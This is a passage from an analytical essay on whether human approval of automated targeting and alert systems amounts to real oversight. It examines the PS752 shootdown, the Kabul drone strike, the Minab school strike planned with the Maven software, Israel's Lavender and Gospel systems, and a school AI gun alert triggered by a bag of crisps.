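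Under Iran's rules, operators who can't reach the coordination centre and have no command to fire "are not authorized to fire", according to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran. If the operator had learned that rule, he disobeyed a clear order. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that he may have been a trainer on the system, which would make it less likely that he didn't know the rule.

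But he may have thought another order mattered more. Hajizadeh said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit to be vigilant. "Fingers were hovering over buttons to fire," he said. An operator who believed a missile was about to hit Tehran would have had to choose between his duty to stop it and his duty to wait for permission. The Canadian team thinks Iran had probably delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but that the operator himself was very unlikely to have it. Iran has not published his orders, so it is not known whether he misunderstood how far the delegation went.

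The operator had another chance to reconsider after the first launch. Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off the missile's radar guidance in flight. Instead, he saw that the target was still moving and fired again 30 seconds after the first shot, evidently checking whether his weapon had worked rather than whether he had chosen the right target.

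### Where Canada and Ukraine disagree with Iran

Canada's team found nothing to contradict Iran's claims that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without approval, and it found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. It thinks the launcher was probably misaligned, but doubts Iran's explanation of when and how that happened. Crews don't normally need to realign a launcher after moving it 100 metres under its own power. They might need to after transporting it by trailer, because they usually switch the system off for the journey.

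The dispute over when the radar was on matters because other airliners had taken off before PS752. If the radar was on and misaligned after 04:54, four of them would probably have appeared to come from the direction of Iraq. An operator following Iran's procedures should have reported them, and his superiors should have noticed that he was describing ordinary departures as coming from the wrong direction. If the radar was off until 06:07, as Iran seems to claim, PS752 may have been one of the first aircraft he saw, which would explain why nobody caught the error. But it is hard to see why a unit on the highest level of alert would have sat idle for more than an hour.

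The Government of Canada concludes that the unit was probably operating throughout and that its superiors very likely missed several chances to correct it. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody has published a record of earlier calls from the operator, and outsiders can't check the classified evidence. Canada was also seeking reparations from Iran. Iran has its own interest in an account that blames one launcher crew for nearly every error and leaves out the crew's superiors.

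The Canadian team could not confirm that the operator ever made the failed call, and pointed out that a communications breakdown should have affected other units as well. If there was a breakdown, the team thinks overload is a more likely cause than jamming. In that case, the high alert would have produced more messages than the network, or the people answering it, could handle. The alert, which had led the operator to expect a missile, would also have made it harder for him to find out that he was wrong.

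Canada's strongest criticism concerns the hours before the launch. Iran put missile units on high alert close to an international airport, judged the risk of misidentifying departing airliners to be "low" and kept the airspace open without warning airlines. The only precaution that applied to PS752 was military clearance before departure, so some part of Iran's air-defence organization knew an airliner was about to leave. The clearance could protect the aircraft only if that information reached the launcher, and Iran has not shown whether anyone sent it.

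*Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) gives the view of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which had a limited part in the inquiry. The Board calls the misalignment explanation plausible but notes that Iran provided no evidence for it. It also objects that Iran's investigators treated military activities as outside their remit, so their final report contains no account of the operator's training, the failed communications or the supervision of his unit. The investigators had claimed in 2020 that new military measures made a repeat "improbable", but they did not describe the measures, so nobody outside Iran can judge them.

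Ukraine was less willing to accept that the shooting was a mistake. In a statement carried by the news agency UNIAN, its foreign ministry refused to "blindly believe any verbal version" that Iran had not backed with real evidence. It complained that Iran had ignored more than 90 pages of comments on the draft report. Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba called the published version "a cynical attempt to hide true causes", according to Ukrinform's *UIA plane crash*. Ukraine told the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, that the report failed to meet the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine expresses its position on Iran's report on causes of UIA plane*. The Council later rejected Iran's attempt to block a case brought by four states whose citizens had died, according to 112.ua's *ICAO Council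 rejected Iran's attempt to evade responsibility for the downing of*.

Ukraine's doubts about the evidence are reasonable, but they don't make a deliberate attack on an airliner more likely. The misalignment explains why the operator could have seen a threat, and the Canadian team found no sign of intent even with access to intelligence. Why one operator's mistake was enough to cause the launch remains largely unexplained.

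### "Reasonable certainty" in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. Those who decided to fire had hours, and communications had not collapsed. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where the United States was evacuating people, and American forces expected another attack.

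Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike cell based in Qatar wrongly identified Ahmadi as a potential threat and followed his car around Kabul. Rev's *Pentagon Announces Civilian Deaths in Kabul Airstrike* (2021) is a transcript of the 17 September briefing at which the Pentagon admitted killing ten civilians. At the briefing, General Franklin McKenzie, head of US Central Command, defended the decision to strike as self-defence based on "reasonable certainty".

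American forces have used "reasonable certainty" to describe how confident they must be that a target is legitimate. A 2013 presidential policy for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities set a higher standard of "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Neither phrase has an official percentage, so an officer can honestly report reasonable certainty at 60% or at 95%, and a superior who hears the phrase may assume the higher figure.

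Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul drone strike. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that he blamed confirmation bias, limited communication and the heightened threat. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence.

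Confirmation bias can make analysts falsely confident after watching someone for a long time. Suppose that 1 in 100 cars matching an intelligence warning carries a bomb, and that analysts see the driver do five unrelated things, such as collecting a bag or loading containers. If they judge each action to be three times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, they will put the chance that he is a bomber at 71%. If each action is really only 1.2 times as likely from a bomber, the chance is about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but hours of real surveillance can also add little evidence, because most of what a bomber does before an attack looks like what other drivers do.

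Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike, IG* reports that Said also found evidence of a child at the scene two minutes before the strike. He noted that he had weeks to study the data, while the strike cell had to interpret it "in a matter of hours". This is a fair warning against hindsight but a less persuasive defence of the cell's confidence, since people who know they have had little time to examine their evidence should be less sure of it.

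In practice, "reasonable certainty" described how sure the strike cell felt. The standard did not specify which innocent explanations the cell had to rule out, or who should try to prove the cell wrong. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence that can support such strikes "often razor thin". The Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) described the Kabul strike as one of a series of similar mistakes over twenty years and demanded changes to American targeting policy. Central Command conducted the first inquiry into the strike. The defense secretary then ordered a second, Said's, from investigators outside the planners' chain of command, and it reached largely the same conclusions. Their agreement makes the findings more credible, but both inquiries were conducted by the armed forces that carried out the strike.

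### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target. The Protocol counts defensive violence against an enemy as an attack, so the duty also applies to firing an air-defence missile.

Many states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A check that would take an hour isn't feasible for a crew that has one minute. It may well have been feasible for the commanders who positioned that crew next to an airport, and they can't use a shortage of time they created as an excuse. The duty to cancel a strike also applies to facts that become apparent late. If a child appears on a screen two minutes before a strike, that can change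 what the law requires, provided somebody notices and can reach the person with the power to stop it.

Under Article 50, a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker must similarly presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy isn't using houses, schools or other normally civilian objects for military action. Both rules apply when verification fails to produce an answer. A missing IFF reply can't reverse them, because failing to prove that someone is a civilian doesn't prove that they are a fighter.

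Article 52 fits an unidentified radar track badly. It was written for doubts about how the enemy is using an object whose normal purpose is known, such as a school that enemy troops may have moved into. A crew that sees only a moving symbol doesn't know whether the object is an airliner or a missile. Even if Article 52 doesn't apply for that reason, any passengers would still be civilians under Article 50, and the crew would still have a duty to verify the target.

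Iran and the United States signed the Protocol but have not ratified it. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states accept as binding through general practice. The duty to take feasible precautions is widely accepted as part of customary law, but the rule of doubt is more contested. In its law of war manual, the Pentagon used to deny that customary law required a presumption of civilian status. In a 2023 revision, it instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

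### How much doubt is too much

Even good intelligence leaves some chance of error, so armies could hardly attack anything if any doubt at all triggered the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a different test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It held that soldiers must not attack a person if, in the circumstances and on the information available, it is unreasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

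The British approach recognizes that hesitation can also get people killed. A crew that waits until it has no serious doubt about an incoming missile may wait too long, and an enemy can exploit a strict rule by making its fighters look like civilians. The drawback is that the risk to the troops counts twice. It already shortens the time in which they can verify a target. If it also raises the amount of doubt the law allows, frightened soldiers may fire on much weaker evidence when fear makes them likely to misread it.

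The reasonable-belief test partly avoids that problem because it depends on what the evidence supported, not on how sincerely the attacker believed in the threat. But it doesn't specify how likely it must be that a target is hostile for the belief to be reasonable. A lawyer who accepts 51% and one who demands 90% can both apply the test. The higher figure seems easier to defend for a planned strike on a house, where waiting may do little harm. When a suspected missile is a few seconds away, demanding 90% could let many real attacks through.

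### Self-defence

In an ordinary attack, the person with the weapon mainly has to establish whether the target is a soldier, a fighter, a military vehicle or a civilian, but under self-defence rules they mainly have to establish what the target is about to do. An American crew that sees hostile intent may fire without first establishing whether the attacker belongs to an enemy force, though its response must still be necessary and proportionate to the threat.

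That makes sense when a driver is accelerating towards a checkpoint, because the guards can see his conduct directly and have no other evidence. It works less well at a distance. The Kabul strike cell had to infer both who Ahmadi was and what he intended from the same few hours of video and intelligence reports. Calling the strike self-defence made it depend on his intent rather than his identity, and his intent was at least as hard to establish.

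If "imminent" is defined broadly enough to include an attack that is hours away, soldiers can use a rule meant for emergencies to carry out a planned strike. The need for self-defence limits how much checking is feasible only when the danger leaves no time for it. Even though the threat was judged imminent, the cell that followed Ahmadi had hours to look for evidence that he worked for an aid organization.

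## Approving targets without the means to check them

The Kabul strike cell watched its target, but most people who approve a planned strike see only a file. Their approval means little if they couldn't tell that the file was wrong. Oversight requires time, information, competence and authority, and approval is nominal if any of these is missing. Even with a week, an officer can't catch a false entry in the only database they can consult, and five seconds is too little time to use perfect information.

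Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,000 targets on a list are civilian buildings. A reviewer with the means to check rejects 40 of the 50, along with 20 valid targets. Of the 940 targets left, 10, or about 1%, are civilian buildings. A reviewer without the means to check approves all 1,000, of which 5% are civilian buildings. In both cases, officials could truthfully say that a person had approved every target.

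The reviewer who can check approves 98% of the valid targets and 20% of the wrong ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that a target is valid by about 4.9. The nominal reviewer approves valid and wrong targets equally often, so their approval doesn't change the odds.

### The time a thousand targets need

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. Working ten hours a day, one person would need almost 17 days, and ten people would need less than two. Ten minutes is enough to look at a recent image and search the internet for the site, but not to get a new satellite image.

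However, planners chose some of these targets before the last few days. Former military officials describe how the United States handles such fixed targets in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Central Command keeps a list that analysts have built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a closer comparison of satellite images using computer vision software. A wrong entry can therefore stay on the list for years, even though people have plenty of time to correct it.

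### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds while children were in class.

The number of dead is uncertain. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. In March, the UN human rights chief cited a reported 168 dead (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). Tehran's figure was more than 175 (L'Orient Today, *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe*, 2026). ARY News, relaying The New York Times, gave the highest detailed figure, 168 students and 14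 teachers (*Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack*, 2026). The counts of 156 and 157 are probably the most reliable, because they break down the victims and most of the higher figures date from the first weeks.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that a US "targeting error" caused the deaths (Turse 2026, *Pentagon Report*). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility", but it was describing an internal finding. By September,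 the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

The Pentagon has not released the full report. Cooper ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general's findings reached Central Command for review in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg story. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had not named the causes of the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic.

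Most of what is publicly known about the failures inside the American military therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg or The New York Times. Many outlets have repeated Bloomberg's findings, but repetition doesn't confirm them. Some of these officials took part in the inquiry, so they were well placed to know what it found. But the officials chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't check their accounts against the report.

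### An entry nobody corrected

American intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guards. In 2019, an analyst studying possible targets noticed changes there and left a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. The New York Times reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database.

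Old imagery is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 builders had finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. A clear image from that year should have shown a school. The officials needed someone to compare the image with the label, as the analyst had apparently done in 2019.

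The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule. A targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still describes MIDB as the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. If the database wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, the school is probably missing from the no-strike list, so an officer who compares the two lists will find no conflict.

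The problem extends beyond Minab. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, which took more than a year even with new satellite imagery. Analysts could not do the same for Iran in the last week before a war, however much overtime they worked.

### The final days before the strike

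In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran, and officials told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalize targets. Planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before those forces could respond, and the naval branch of the Revolutionary Guards was high on Central Command's list.

Staff entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System. The software, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan strikes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes.

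Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target, according to the officials, who did not know why the personnel expected this. If Maven had no such function, the lack of a warning was not evidence that the intelligence was current or consistent. Suppose that 10 entries in a list of 1,000 are out of date. If the software flags 9 of them and staff remove those, 1 of the remaining 991 entries is out of date. If the software doesn't check for old data, all 10 remain. Staff see a list without warnings in both cases, and they can't tell how far to trust it unless they know what the software checks.

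Relying on Maven in this way looks like an error of omission, but it counts as automation bias only if the staff could reasonably have found contrary evidence. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, so anyone with a few minutes and a reason to look could easily have found it. If the deadline left staff no time to look, their approval was nominal, and whoever set the deadline is mainly at fault.

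A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Even if Palantir's statement is entirely accurate, the staff were relying on a check that the company says it never had a duty to provide. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

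The Pentagon also had specialists in protecting civilians, whose numbers had grown after the Kabul strike. Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory.

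American doctrine includes another, optional check called target vetting, in which officials reassess the intelligence on a target and look at new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven programme, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. Even reviewers with enough time may therefore have lacked the skill to verify targets.

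### Intelligence, software, haste or staffing

The case for blaming human intelligence work is strong, though "human error" is too broad a description. Analysts had classified the site long before anyone entered it into Maven, and nobody corrected the entry when the building changed. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since software can compare images and search public records faster than people can. But the analyst who wrote the 2019 remark had noticed the right thing. The officials who ran the intelligence system were mainly at fault, because a correct observation could be entered into one tool and never reach the database that mattered.

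The evidence about AI is thinner. Anonymous officials say some personnel relied on it too much, but that doesn't establish how many did or whether any of them would otherwise have checked the school. Accounts also differ on what the software did. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents. He also writes that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site already on file. Neither account shows that an AI model classified the school as a military building. The best-supported criticism is that people trusted the software to catch an error that was already in its data.

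Political haste helps explain why the last reviewers missed the error, though not why the entry stayed wrong from 2019 to 2026. The planners also had less reason to hurry with this building than with, say, a missile launcher about to fire. If reviewers had no recent information about a fixed site, they could have postponed the strike and checked the site properly. Commanders would have lost some of the initial shock of the attack, but they could still have struck the site later if it turned out to be military.

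The staffing cuts removed people whose job was to map where civilians lived, worked and studied. Their review was therefore the late check most likely to have caught the mistake, although the officials weren't sure it would have. Restoring all ten staff would not have helped if planners had still not involved them.

Correcting the database in 2019 would almost certainly have saved the school. A slower schedule, a full civilian-protection team or a more sceptical view of Maven would each have given someone another chance to save it. The armed forces need those later chances to catch mistakes because a database covering several countries will always contain some.

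### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher judgement, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building, and the mission found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failures went beyond negligence because the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Hindustan Times notes that the finding is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the mission's reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

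The mission's finding of recklessness depends on who was aware of the risk. According to Bloomberg, the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had no part in the strike, and the commanders who ordered it never saw the remark. Perhaps nobody involved in the attack knew of a specific reason to doubt this building. But senior officials knew the database was deficient, because government auditors had told them six years earlier. It is debatable whether that general knowledge amounts to recklessness about one school, but ordering more than 1,000 strikes from such a database, on a shortened schedule and without the usual civilian-protection review, makes the charge harder to dismiss.

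The mission also reports that the United States struck because of intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources mention only the old classification. Both accounts could be true if planners thought the commander was inside a building that they already believed to be military. In that case, someone was presumably examining the site shortly before the attack, and the failure to recognize a school would be harder to excuse. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev, so it had to judge the decision without an official American account.

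### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Minab entry was years old, but Israeli intelligence officers described new target lists for Gaza that grew faster than the officers could properly check them. In +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on two decision-support systems, relying mostly on interviews with unnamed officers. According to his articles, the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

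In *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023), Abraham cited Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who had said that a new system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year. Spending ten minutes on each of 100 targets would take almost 17 hours. One of Abraham's sources said a person looked at the Gospel's targets before an attack but did not need to spend much time on them.

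Abraham's *Lavender* (April 2024) drew on interviews with six intelligence officers, who said the Lavender system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

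If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would be wrong. A random sample of 300 can estimate such a rate to within about three or four percentage points. Its main weakness is that it can't identify which of the remaining names are wrong. An officer deciding whether to bomb a man's house still has to find out whether that man was listed by mistake, and the legal duty to verify applies to that attack. The rate could also change if the military lowered the score at which it counted someone as a militant, as Abraham's sources said it sometimes did.

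Checking that the target is male catches few of these errors. Suppose 100 names in 1,000 are wrong and 20 of those belong to women. Removing those 20 reduces the error rate from 10% to about 8%. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of these people could easily be men.

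The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he handled dozens a day. At that rate, fifty targets take less than 17 minutes. He presumably had other work, but lack of time was apparently not the only reason the checks were so short. His superiors had decided that he didn't need to look at the evidence, so his approval would presumably have been nominal even on a day with few targets.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement published by The Guardian in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

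Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk, also reported by The Guardian. An officer in charge of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that used known members of a group to find others. But he said people, not the software, made the decisions.

Later reporting conflicts with parts of Abraham's account and supports others. In December 2024, The Washington Post cited an Israeli intelligence official who said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation and that the Gospel made no decisions by itself. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The article also described disagreement inside the military over whether intelligence from AI received enough scrutiny. That month, The New York Times reported that an order issued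 on 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham had given a figure of 15 or 20 for strikes on junior militants.

The official accounts mostly describe what the rules required, while Abraham's sources described what they did. A rule requiring an officer's signature is compatible with the sources' accounts, since an officer can sign off on a recommendation after 20 seconds, but the claim that analysts examined every target independently contradicts them. Practice may also have differed between units and changed during the war, so six officers could have described their own work accurately without describing everyone's. The public evidence is strong enough to conclude that some officers gave nominal approval, but not to treat the 20 seconds and the 10% as averages for the whole war.

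### How each reviewer comes to rely on the others

Many militaries respond to worries about nominal approval by adding reviewers. In the American process, a planned target can pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If five reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of catching a wrong target, about 3% of wrong targets get past all five. But if each relaxes because there are four others, and catches only 10%, about 59% get through, which is more than the 50% that one careful reviewer working alone would miss.

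Even careful reviewers can miss an error when each checks something different. An imagery specialist might confirm that the coordinates match the building. A lawyer might then accept that it is a naval facility and assess whether the expected harm to civilians nearby is excessive. A commander sees that the lawyer has cleared the strike and judges whether it serves the plan, and the launch crew receives only coordinates. Each of them can do their job properly without anyone checking whether the building is still a naval facility. The public record doesn't establish whether the Minab reviewers divided the work this way, but that would explain how so many people could approve a strike on a school.

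Repeated reviews can make a bad target entry seem more reliable. If five people have reviewed a building since 2019 without changing its classification, a sixth may count this as five confirmations. But if none of the five checked whether the building's use had changed, their reviews add no evidence that it is still military. People can also rely on software to catch errors. At Central Command, some staff expected Maven to find bad data, while Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility.

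### Who gets the blame

When something goes wrong, investigators can most easily identify the last person who acted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, she argues, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director after White's death fits her description fairly well.

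The last person to approve a target can still deserve blame. An officer with ten minutes, an internet connection and the authority to refuse has the means to check the target, so "everyone else approved it" should not count for much as an excuse. Making that officer answer for accuracy may also improve the checking, as it did in the experiments by Skitka and her colleagues. Accountability does little for someone who has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence, and who may only learn to document that they followed the procedure.

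A long chain can also end with nobody taking the blame. In June 2026, Trump said it might never be possible to determine who was at fault for Minab, and the Pentagon has not publicly named anyone responsible. In November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, arguing that Hegseth had systematically dismantled the rules for protecting civilians and that this led to the strike, according to Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. Hegseth did cut the staff who might have reviewed the school, but proving that the cuts caused the deaths would require evidence that those staff would have seen the file, recognized the mistake and persuaded a commander to remove the target.

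## Armed police acting on automated alerts

The people who approved the Minab strike never came within sight of the school. Police officers who answer an automated alert can look for themselves, but they arrive with a short description of what to expect, which several people may have reworded before it reached them.

### What each person leaves out

Suppose a school camera films a man with something dark in his hand. The software sends a security guard an image, the time, a confidence score of 70% and the words "possible gun". The guard phones the police and reports that the cameras have spotted a man with a gun. The dispatcher picks "person with a weapon" from a list of categories and tells patrol officers there is an armed suspect at the school. The officers arrive with their guns drawn.

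Nobody in this invented chain lied. The guard left out the score because he didn't know what it meant, and the dispatcher's list had no category for a possible gun detected by a computer. Both also had reason to prefer the stronger wording, because an officer who isn't warned about a real gun may die.

Dropping the word "possible" from an alert probably does less damage than dropping its source. An officer who hears "armed suspect" is likely to assume that a person saw a gun. If 30 in 100 such witness reports are right, but only 1 in 100 camera alerts is, the officer will think a gun is 30 times as likely as it is. Officers also need the image to judge the object for themselves, and the time of the alert to tell whether somebody has already checked it.

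People can also leave out doubts when they pass on a report without any machine involved. In November 2014, a man phoned the police in Cleveland, Ohio, about someone pointing a pistol in a park. He said the gun was "probably fake" and the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but the call-taker didn't pass on either remark. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a replica gun, within about two seconds of arriving.

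### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting with three friends for a ride home. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Software from the company Omnilert searches the school's camera footage for objects resembling firearms, and it flagged what he was holding.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives all the times below except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' November 2026 lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the students' allegations.

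| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

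Omnilert's staff had looked at an image before forwarding the alert and missed the mistake. The three officials caught it within two minutes. They had the time, information and competence to judge the alert, and the authority to cancel it in Omnilert's system, but they had no control over a phone call to the precinct.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet that covered an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal was supposed to receive it only for information, and to take any concerns to the central security office. She opened a link in a text message, watched the video on her phone and zoomed in. The inspector general found that zooming in could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she had tried to reach the safety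 staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

She apparently had doubts too. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica report, she told the resource officer that the object might not be a weapon. By the time the first patrol car arrived, the report described a person "with a weapon". The public record doesn't show whether the resource officer, the precinct or a dispatcher dropped her caveat.

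The students allege that she sent a screenshot, which the resource officer forwarded to the police. A screenshot doesn't update, so anyone who received it after 7:17 saw the alert as it had looked at 7:04, with no sign that three people had since rejected it. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that, according to the students, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

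At least six police cars pulled up. According to the complaint, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. Allen told The Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket a few minutes earlier. If he had reached for it to explain, an officer expecting a gun could easily have mistaken the movement for an attack. As the officers left, one thanked the boys for not running, saying that running "would have been a real problem".

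Accounts differ on how much looking at the picture would have helped. The students' lawyers say the officers had the picture and didn't review it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Omnilert told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that the image closely resembled a gun. Allen said it looked like a bag of crisps when an officer showed it to him. The three officials' view is the best evidence because they saw no weapon in the images before anyone knew the outcome.

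Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* quotes one of the lawyers, who said the case was about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That fits the responding officers if they had the picture and ignored it, but it fits the principal less well. If she called for help even though she thought the object might not be a weapon, she was mostly making her own judgment that she couldn't ignore a small chance of a gun at her school.

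### What the cancellation was worth

The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. The system's record suggests that nobody should read such a score as the chance of a real gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts to the district, fewer than 4 of which would require notifying the police.

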